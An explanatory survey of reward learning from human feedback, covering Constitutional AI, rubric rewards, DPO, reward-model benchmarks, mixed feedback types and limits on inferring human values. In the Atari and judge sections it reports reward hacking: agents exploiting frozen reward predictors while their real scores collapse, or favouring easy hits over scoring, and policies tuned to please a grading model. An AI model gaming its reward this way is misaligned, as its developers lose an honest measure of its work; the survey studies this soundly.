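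Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new assistants were also almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite even, because the evaluators had been told to prefer a reply that explains its objection over an evasive one. The human comparisons used to train the other assistants were collected before those instructions, so their reward predictor had probably learned to reward evasive replies. The result shows that principles can replace this set of human labels, but it is weaker evidence that they would outperform labels collected under the newer instructions.

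In these experiments, people still wrote the principles, the examples of how to apply them, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. They also made all the comparisons about helpfulness and judged the finished assistants. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles ad hoc, and think that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

Constitutional AI's sixteen short principles are too general to settle 182,831 cases by themselves. A language model can't tell from the word "ethical" alone whether a joke about a politician is acceptable, so it has to rely on what it absorbed in training. Delphi needed 1.7 million explicit judgements, while Constitutional AI relies on judgements that are implicit in a vast amount of text and that nobody has selected or checked. But outsiders can read and criticise the principles, whereas nobody can summarise tens of thousands of comparisons. Principles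 are also easy to revise. Some assistants became preachy after long training and told people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", and rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Judges and rubrics

A language model that can compare two answers can also score one directly, and developers can use that score as the reward without training a separate predictor. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, calls language models used this way generative reward models. They can write a critique before giving a score, which lets people read the reasons for it. These critiques aren't always reliable, however. Bai and colleagues found that many of their model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, though its rewritten answers were still generally less harmful.

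Recent work gives these judges more to go on. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate checklist, or rubric, for every prompt. A strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to guide it, and marks them as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

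r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The criterion's weight, wⱼ, is 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important, 0.3 if it is optional and 0.9 if it concerns avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric might require advice to call an ambulance (essential), a question about other symptoms (important), plain language (optional) and no suggestion to wait and see (pitfall). An answer that omits the ambulance but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. An answer that recommends the ambulance and avoids the pitfall, but meets neither of the other two criteria, gets the same score, though doctors would not consider the two answers equally good.

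Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, but the weighing then happens inside the judge, where nobody can inspect it.

They trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 20,000 medical prompts, and another on about 20,000 science prompts. Compared with rewards from a judge without a rubric, the best method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini, a small model, both gave the rewards and graded the medical answers, so part of the medical gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The science test has fixed correct answers, which makes its smaller gain more trustworthy.

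A further experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench itself, compared different sources for the reward:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

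The paper claims that even its weakest rubrics clearly beat scoring against a reference answer, but a result of 32.0% against 31.7% hardly supports this. The last three rows show more clearly that a model can write rubrics about as useful as people's if it has a good answer to work from, and less useful ones if it doesn't. In these results, human judgement matters mainly because it supplies the good answer.

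Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every prompt. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what individual prompts required. The general principles of a constitution may leave similar gaps for the model to fill.

Work on rubrics has continued in 2026. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use feedback from subject-matter experts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the ways rubrics fail and has a separate category for mistakes that the rubric did not cause. Such mistakes are possible even with a perfect rubric, because the result also depends on the model that applies it.

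### Training without a predictor

Most of what people care about has no answer key, but in mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a learned predictor because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one or run tests on the code. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is a rubric with a single criterion. A correct answer can still rest on bad reasoning, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

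Another approach keeps the human comparisons and removes the predictor. *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises the best-known version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. The idea follows from the formula for the best policy above. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Any policy therefore implies a score for every answer, namely how much more likely the answer has become since training began. DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until it fits the human choices. A related method, KTO, needs only a verdict on whether a single answer is desirable.

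DPO does not need a separate reward predictor or reinforcement learning, but it learns from the same preference data and makes the same assumption about how people choose. If labellers reward copying, the policy will learn to copy with either method. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward predictors, ranked the implied scores of DPO models alongside predictors trained in the usual way.

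### What have the predictors learned?

Most of the results above are win rates, which show that people like what a trained model writes. Ziegler's labellers also liked the copied summaries, so win rates don't show what a predictor responds to. To find that out, researchers have to give the predictor pairs of texts that differ in a known way.

Stiennon and colleagues tested a reward predictor with 6.7 billion parameters on edited summaries. When they swapped people's roles in a summary, for example by changing which partner had left the other, the predictor scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. They also had labellers improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The predictor scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, these figures fell to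 62.6% for the predictor and 76.4% for people. The predictor had learned a good deal about meaning, but it was biased towards longer summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a predictor learns more than the habits of the particular contractors who labelled its training data. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained each predictor on four of them. The predictors matched 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the contractors left out. The small drop suggests that the predictors had learned standards the contractors shared. But all the contractors had worked under the same instructions, so the test can't show whether those standards came from their own values or from OpenAI's guidelines.

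Reward predictors for language models are most clearly weak at judging honesty. Bai, Jones and colleagues tested their predictor on pairs of replies written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the better reply 86% of the time, while other researchers had reported an average of 75% for people. But it was confidently wrong on three pairs. In each, the better reply admitted ignorance, while the worse one sounded expert but was misleading. One of these misleading replies explained American presidential elections fluently but claimed that there are 270 electors. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.

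The crowdworkers had been told that lying isn't helpful, but nobody expected them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. They surely cared whether the links worked, but their comparisons recorded which reply looked better to someone who hadn't clicked the links.

Newer predictors are better at this. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 prompts in six areas. For most of them, the predictor must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best predictor in the paper, which has eight billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety and 84.6% on factual accuracy, but 66.3% on following precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. It did much better than that predictor on mathematics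 but worse on safety. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show how well the best judges perform in 2026.

The benchmark deliberately covers the easier part of the problem. Malik and colleagues wanted answers that are right or wrong, because they consider people's preferences too subjective to serve as a standard. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and two language models have to agree on which answers are factually accurate. The researchers also took care with safety questions on topics where users might disagree about what a model should do. A predictor can score 96.7% on the safety questions without having learned anything about hard moral choices.

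A high score does not guarantee good results from training either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best predictors, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply if the predictor and the policy come from different language model families, whatever the predictor's score.

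On this evidence, the predictors capture qualities that a reader can recognise in the text itself: whether an answer addresses the question, keeps to the facts in a supplied document, stays polite and refuses an obviously harmful request. These are real values that depend on context, and nobody has managed to write them as a formula, so this is a considerable advance on the backflip. The predictors are less reliable where a reader would have to check something outside the text, and comparisons of texts contain almost nothing about what happens after the conversation. For example, a person who asks about chest pain wants to survive, but readers compare the answers without learning whether she did. Ouyang's contractors didn't even know where customers would use the answers they ranked.

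## How can several kinds of human data train one predictor?

Developers of language models already collect several kinds of human data, but they rarely train the predictor on more than one kind. InstructGPT used demonstrations only to train its policy, and Constitutional AI converted its principles into comparisons before training the predictor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists both of these approaches, along with a third that treats every kind of data as evidence about the same hidden reward function. The third approach requires a rule for how much weight to give a demonstration, a comparison or a push on a robot's arm.

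### What does each kind of data reveal?

The owner of the dish-clearing robot could steer its arm through the task, choose the better of two clips, give a clip a score out of ten, push the arm away from a glass, or tell the robot to keep glasses upright.

| Kind of data | What it reveals | What it costs the person | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two behaviours is better | Seconds for a short clip, and no skill at the task | How much better it is, and the value of anything both clips share |
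| Demonstration | A whole sequence of good actions | Skill, equipment and the time to do the task | The reasons for the actions, and the value of situations off the demonstrated path |
| Score | Roughly how good one behaviour is | Seconds, plus the effort of keeping a steady standard | Which moment earned the score, and differences within one grade |
| Correction | What was wrong with a movement, and a better one | Attention while the robot works | Anything the robot has not yet got wrong in front of her |
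| Instruction | A goal or limit that covers many situations | One sentence | What the words require in each situation, and how to weigh them against other goals |

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, note that a comparison of two trajectories provides at most one bit of information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put the yield at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Comparisons also hide the size of a difference. A person gives the same answer whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 100 or one worth 11. The predictor can learn that 100 is much more than 11 only if it happens to get other pairs that link the two. Richer questions help somewhat, such as the rankings, choices among many trajectories, and scaled comparisons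 that Bıyık (2022) studies in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

A demonstration contains an action for every step, so it conveys much more information if the person can give a good one. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that robot controls are noisy and often have fewer degrees of freedom than the robot. A clumsy demonstration may therefore show only the movements the controls allowed, rather than the ones the person wanted.

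A robot can also infer more from feedback than the person meant. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot has to reach a goal without breaking vases, and breaking one on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet. If the person only approves or disapproves of actions, the robot treats both breakages as equally bad. If she corrects an action, the robot treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable, including harmless ones. If she demonstrates a safe action and the robot had planned a different one, it marks its planned action as unacceptable, even if that action was just as safe.

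### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for all these kinds of data. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she tends to choose options with a higher reward:

P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here c* is the option she chose, and the sum runs over every option c in the set C that she could have chosen. The function ψ links each option to a trajectory, because a reward function can rate a robot's movements but not a sentence or a push. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the best option approaches 1. With two clips and a β of 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

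To use it for a new kind of data, a researcher has to specify what the person could have done instead:

- For a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen.
- For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories she could have demonstrated.
- For a correction, they are all the ways she could have pushed the arm at that moment. Each push stands for the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position.

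Some sets of options are less obvious. A person who switches the robot off could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do. A person who gives an instruction could have given a different one. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted that would have told the robot to stay put. Jeon and colleagues also include the state of a room before the robot arrives. If a carpet between the robot and its goal is pristine, people have probably been walking around it.

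They illustrate the difference between kinds of data with a robot that has to reach a goal across a room with a rug in it. A person compares a route across the rug with a route around it and prefers the route around it. This rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good, since both routes end there. A demonstration of the route around the rug also shows that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

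Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the formula describes the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β. This is a reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

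### Two guesses about the owner

Suppose the dish-clearing robot considers only two reward functions and gives them even odds. In one the owner mainly wants speed, and in the other she mainly wants care:

| Behaviour | Reward if she wants speed | Reward if she wants care |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the dishes one by one | 1 | 2 |
| Carry them in one stack | 2 | 1 |
| Leave them on the table | 0 | 0 |

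She demonstrates by carrying the dishes one by one. With β set to 1 for demonstrations, the probability of this choice if she wants speed is e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 2.72 / 11.11, or 0.245. If she wants care, it is e² / 11.11, or 0.665. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each probability by the prior of 0.5 and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The probability that she wants care rises from 0.5 to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.73.

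Next the robot shows her two clips, one of a stack and one of single dishes, and she prefers the single dishes. Comparing clips is easier than steering an arm, so take β as 2. The probability of her answer is e² / (e² + e⁴) = 0.119 if she wants speed and e⁴ / (e² + e⁴) = 0.881 if she wants care. The robot now starts from 0.73 and not from 0.5:

(0.73 × 0.881) / (0.73 × 0.881 + 0.27 × 0.119) = 0.95

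If she had preferred the stack, the probability of care would have fallen to 0.27, below where it started. The comparison has more weight than the demonstration because its β is higher, so the choice of β determines the relative weight of each kind of data.

The set of options matters just as much. Suppose the owner could not have carried a stack with the joystick, so her only options were single dishes or none. The same demonstration then has a probability of 0.73 if she wants speed and 0.88 if she wants care, and the probability that she wants care rises only to 0.55. A robot that wrongly assumes she could have carried a stack will mistake a limit of the joystick for a preference. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk for every kind of data in which nobody shows the person her options. They add that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than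 one a designer would have written by hand.

As more data arrives, the robot multiplies in the likelihood of each new answer, as long as each answer depends only on the reward and not on the other answers. Nobody can list all the trajectories a person might have demonstrated, or all the reward functions a neural network can represent, so practical methods approximate the calculation.

### Nine Atari games

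Ibarz and colleagues, at DeepMind and OpenAI, had already combined demonstrations with comparisons on a larger scale. The 2017 method depended on the agent stumbling on something worth judging. In games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that explores at random hardly ever does, so its judges have nothing useful to compare. Demonstrations can take the agent to the interesting parts of the game. The training went as follows:

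1. An expert game tester played each game between three and nine times, which came to between 12 and 84 minutes of play.
2. The policy learned to imitate the expert.
3. The policy played, and a judge compared 500 pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long. In some runs, a program added 1,000 free comparisons by pairing every one of these clips with a random clip of the expert and marking the expert's as better.
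4. The predictor learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards.
5. The policy then played for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. The judge kept comparing new clips, and the predictor kept learning from all the answers so far. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work.

The demonstrations mainly shaped the policy, and a term in its training favoured the expert's actions throughout. They influenced the predictor only through the automatic comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the game score replaced the human judge.

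Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, or in all but *Private Eye* according to its results section. In six games, the smallest number of comparisons, 1,133, was enough to do this. Agents without demonstrations made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In *Qbert*, agents trained with demonstrations and the smallest set of comparisons performed better than those trained with the full set of comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance, and a single demonstrated game often improved performance significantly.

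Beating imitation was a low bar, however, because imitation does badly in most Atari games. The next table sets the expert's average score beside the scores of agents trained on demonstrations, all 6,800 comparisons and the automatic ones. The last column is for agents that learned from the same demonstrations and the game's own score:

| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game score |
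|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Qbert* | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In six games the agent performed much worse than the person it had learned from. It did worst in *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to rescue divers and bring them to the surface. The agent never learned to surface, because it could gain more predicted reward by staying underwater and shooting. Ibarz and colleagues blame this partly on the comparisons, which did not show how much more a rescue is worth than a hit.

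Mixing the two kinds of data sometimes hurt performance. The expert played *Enduro* poorly, and favouring his actions held the agent back. When the researchers gradually removed the term that favoured his actions, the agent improved in *Enduro* but got worse in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where it needed the guidance. In *Breakout*, the automatic comparisons marked the expert's play as better than the agent's, although he never used the game's best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. In *Private Eye*, adding comparisons to the demonstrations greatly reduced performance unless the researchers also included the automatic comparisons.

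Contractors replaced the program in some runs. The results were similar in most games and better in *BeamRider*, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, which noticeably harmed only *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their attempts to help the agent were a bigger problem. They penalised deaths in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The same habit can also be useful, as in 2017, when judges helped the agent in *Enduro* by rewarding progress.

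### The frozen predictor

Ibarz and colleagues then took the predictor from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though the predictor had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons, and in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the predictor overvalued.

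In most games, the frozen predictors trained on the program's answers tracked the true reward reasonably well, especially when the researchers added up the rewards over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues think agents exploited predicted rewards that came slightly too early or too late.

In the original runs, new comparisons had fixed such loopholes, as they can correct the endless rallies in *Pong*. A new agent presumably explores in a different order and finds loopholes the first one never reached. The researchers saw lasting exploits only with frozen predictors, though performance sometimes dropped temporarily in ordinary runs too. So even with demonstrations, they still needed to keep collecting comparisons during training.

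### Demonstrate first, then ask

An Atari agent can train on millions of steps of play and thousands of human answers, but the owner of a robot arm will not answer 6,800 questions. Palan and colleagues therefore designed DemPref to learn one person's preferences from a few demonstrations and a small number of well-chosen questions.

To make this possible, they assume a simple reward function:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

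Here ξ is a trajectory and Φ(ξ) lists its features, such as how close the arm came to an obstacle. The researchers supply the features, and the system learns only the weights w. It starts by treating every set of weights as equally likely, then updates on the demonstrations with a formula of the kind that Jeon and colleagues later generalised. This narrows the search to a rough region of possible weights. The system then asks the person which of two trajectories she prefers, choosing the pair so that either answer would rule out as much of that region as possible.

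A search for informative pairs can produce two useless trajectories. DemPref therefore keeps the demonstration as a third option and asks the person to rank all three. If she prefers one of the new trajectories, it replaces the demonstration in the next question, so every question includes at least one sensible option.

Fifteen people each spent about 30 minutes using DemPref to train a Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints, to reach for a target. They rated DemPref better than a demonstration-only method at learning the behaviour they wanted, and they preferred using it. Tests with real people and a real robot are rare in this area, but the task was simple and the features that could matter were chosen in advance.

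Bıyık and colleagues proved that demonstrations should come before questions to gain the most information. Intuitively, this is because a robot can adapt its questions to what it already knows but cannot steer a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues found the same order in simulation when they let a program choose between demonstrations and comparisons at each step. In their grid worlds, where the simulated people never made mistakes, demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but narrowed it down further. Using both combined the speed of demonstrations with the precision of comparisons.

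Bıyık and colleagues also changed how the robot chooses its questions. Suppose a self-driving car has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but she can't tell the difference. Their method looks for questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person would be sure of. It also stops asking when another answer would be worth less than the effort of giving it. In two studies with a Fetch robot, people preferred this approach, and it learned more efficiently than the alternatives.

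A fixed order is still crude if the robot can ask for many kinds of data. Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose which situations to ask about and which format to use. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about the groups in which its model has been wrong. It picks a format by weighing how informative the format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer. A bonus for rarely used formats keeps the robot from settling on one too early. Anand and Saisubramanian report that this method made learning more efficient in four simulated settings. But they assume that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows which formats the person likes.

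People may also choose which kind of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that this choice is evidence too. If someone switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path, presumably no small correction would have been good enough.

### When does mixing help?

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of data in ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and highway driving. The six kinds were scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a number for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. A program generated all the data, up to 10,000 examples of each kind per task, and a separate predictor learned from each kind.

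Other kinds of data matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. The program produced the descriptions by grouping similar situations and averaging their true rewards, so the predictor was trained on something close to the right answers. This success would be hard to repeat with people, because a person would have to put an accurate number on thousands of such groups.

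The researchers then combined the six predictors by averaging their outputs. In one running task, the average did as well as the best single predictor. In a walking task, it did only as well as the typical single predictor, or worse. Giving more weight to predictors that were more certain did not reliably fix this. Early tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds of data works better than combining all six.

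Their results also show that a predictor's correlation with the true reward does not always indicate how well agents trained on it will perform. In one task with a humanoid robot, the predictor trained on demonstrations correlated only weakly with the true reward, yet agents trained on it came close to expert performance. With a four-legged robot, predictors correlated strongly with the true reward, but the agents still did poorly.

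Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train one network on all the data at once. They argue against averaging separately trained predictors because each has its own scale and its own way of spreading reward over a task. For every situation and action, their network estimates a reward and its uncertainty. Each kind of data has its own formula for how likely a person's response would be under those rewards, similar to those of Jeon and colleagues, and training makes all the responses together as probable as possible. In a grid world with a cliff, this method scored 100 and averaging separate predictors scored 54.9, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward.

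Baur and colleagues used comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a person halts the agent once it has gone too far wrong. On the same scale, three of the single kinds and the full combination scored as follows:

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
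| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
| *Acrobot* (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| *CartPole* (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| *LunarLander* (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

No single kind of data was best in every task, so collecting all four is sensible when the best kind isn't known in advance. But demonstrations alone worked better than all four together in *LunarLander*, where the expert gave 32 of them, and slightly better in *Acrobot*. In the grids, the kinds had different weaknesses. Demonstrations left the predictor uncertain about everything away from the expert's path. Comparisons could make it overrate places that agents often pass through on the way to the goal. From ratings, it learned where the goal was but little about the area around it.

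The combination in this table received the full amount of every kind of data, so it had more examples than any single kind. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test with the same total number of examples. In the three control tasks at the bottom of the table, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind. In the grids, a single informative kind often beat a mix of several. So part of the advantage in the upper rows probably comes from the extra data, and a person with limited time may do better to provide only the most informative kind.

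Mixing several kinds of data protected the predictor against some bad data. When the simulated comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier than the method assumed, the mixed predictor kept at least 90% of its performance in the first two grids, while predictors trained only on the noisy kind lost far more in most cases. Noisy demonstrations, however, cut the mixed predictor's performance to 38% in one grid and 50% in the other. This matters for real robots because people find demonstrations the hardest kind of data to provide well.

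People supplied data only for the Fetch robot studies and some of the Atari experiments. In the other experiments, programs generated the data, and nearly all the tasks were games, grids or simple movements with a known reward. The programs derived every kind of data from the task's reward function, or from an expert trained on it, so the kinds could differ in detail and noise but were all evidence about the same goal.

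A person's demonstrations and answers to comparisons can favour different reward functions. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they do themselves. Multiplying the probabilities of such a driver's demonstrations and answers would give the most weight to whichever kind of data had the higher β or more examples, whether or not it reflected how she wants the car to drive.

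## What if people act against their values, or disagree?

A driver who says she wants an autonomous car to drive more gently than she does may be driving badly by her own standards, or she may enjoy driving fast and be giving answers that sound responsible. Everything she has done fits both explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that more observation could not settle such questions, even if the observer knew everything a person would ever do.

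### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour with two things that nobody can observe. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns what she wants into actions, and it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π:

p(R) = π

They let the observer know π completely, so further data cannot help, and ask which pairs of p and R could have produced it.

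Take the child in Sotala's example, who points at the wrong tray in the test but takes the bigger bowl at dinner. Two explanations fit both choices:

| What the child wants | Taking the bigger bowl at dinner | Pointing at five treats and getting two |
|---|---|---|
| More treats | Good choice | Mistake |
| Fewer treats | Mistake | Good choice |

Watching her longer would not help, because each new choice is good under one explanation and a mistake under the other. Choices from many situations show what she wants only if the observer also assumes which situations she handles well.

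An opposite explanation exists for any behaviour. For every planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A fairly sensible person who wants R acts exactly like a perverse person who wants the opposite. Any other reward function also fits if the planner ignores it and produces the behaviour π regardless, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

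### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can output the planner and the reward function. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because a short extra step computes the policy from the pair. But some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy, because they contain hardly anything else. In one, the person wants nothing and simply acts as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does in every situation. The opposite pair, −p and −R, is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original pair.

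The explanation most people would accept is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change her mind when someone presents the question differently.

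Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last premise as a conjecture because they can't prove it without a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and anyone who had that definition could use it to find the right pair directly. Even if the conjecture is false, the opposite pair is still about as simple as the sensible one.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They accept that some other language must describe the sensible explanation in a single character, but whoever designed that language would already have to know the explanation.

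### What people assume about one another

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that a machine given a few of these could infer the rest from data.

Observing how a person reasons could help identify their values when their actions fit more than one explanation. Suppose Alice has a strong hand in a poker game and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. An observer who could see whether she reasons from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which explanation is right. But the observer would have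 to assume which processes in her brain represent the cards, since her actions don't reveal that.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which is called resource rationality. The child's mistake in the test is then understandable, because she usually gets what she points at and suppressing that habit takes effort. It is much harder to explain why a child who wants fewer treats would keep taking the bigger bowl. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. Tan and colleagues say only that the assumption may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.

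Anyone who gives this reply accepts their main point, because resource rationality is itself an assumption about people. The reward-rational choice formula also contains such an assumption. A person with reward r and a rationality parameter β of 2 makes exactly the same choices as a person with reward −r and a β of −2, so researchers exclude the second person by requiring β to be positive. Hardly anyone would object to that requirement, and it is enough to rule out the exact opposite of a sensible explanation, but not to determine which of the driver's two kinds of evidence is the mistake.

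### What a wrong model of the person costs

Even a good assumption about people will be wrong in its details. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error in the model of a person distorts the reward a machine infers from her demonstrations.

In the worst case, a small error in the model of how people act can greatly distort the inferred reward. For any demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. Suppose a robot's owner puts a cup down exactly 31.4159 centimetres from the edge of the table. If people who want speed had a compulsion to choose that spot, this action would be overwhelming evidence that the owner wants speed. A model that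 leaves out the compulsion would miss the evidence, even though it is right about nearly everything else such people do. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

They also prove a more reassuring result:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she gets into, and c is a positive constant. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The proof requires choices to change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising that reward further must not make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple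 navigation task where this condition fails.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who cared too much about immediate rewards. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing the spacecraft game *Lunar Lander*. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had flown far enough sideways. A machine that modeled them as near-perfect pilots incorrectly estimated where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate.

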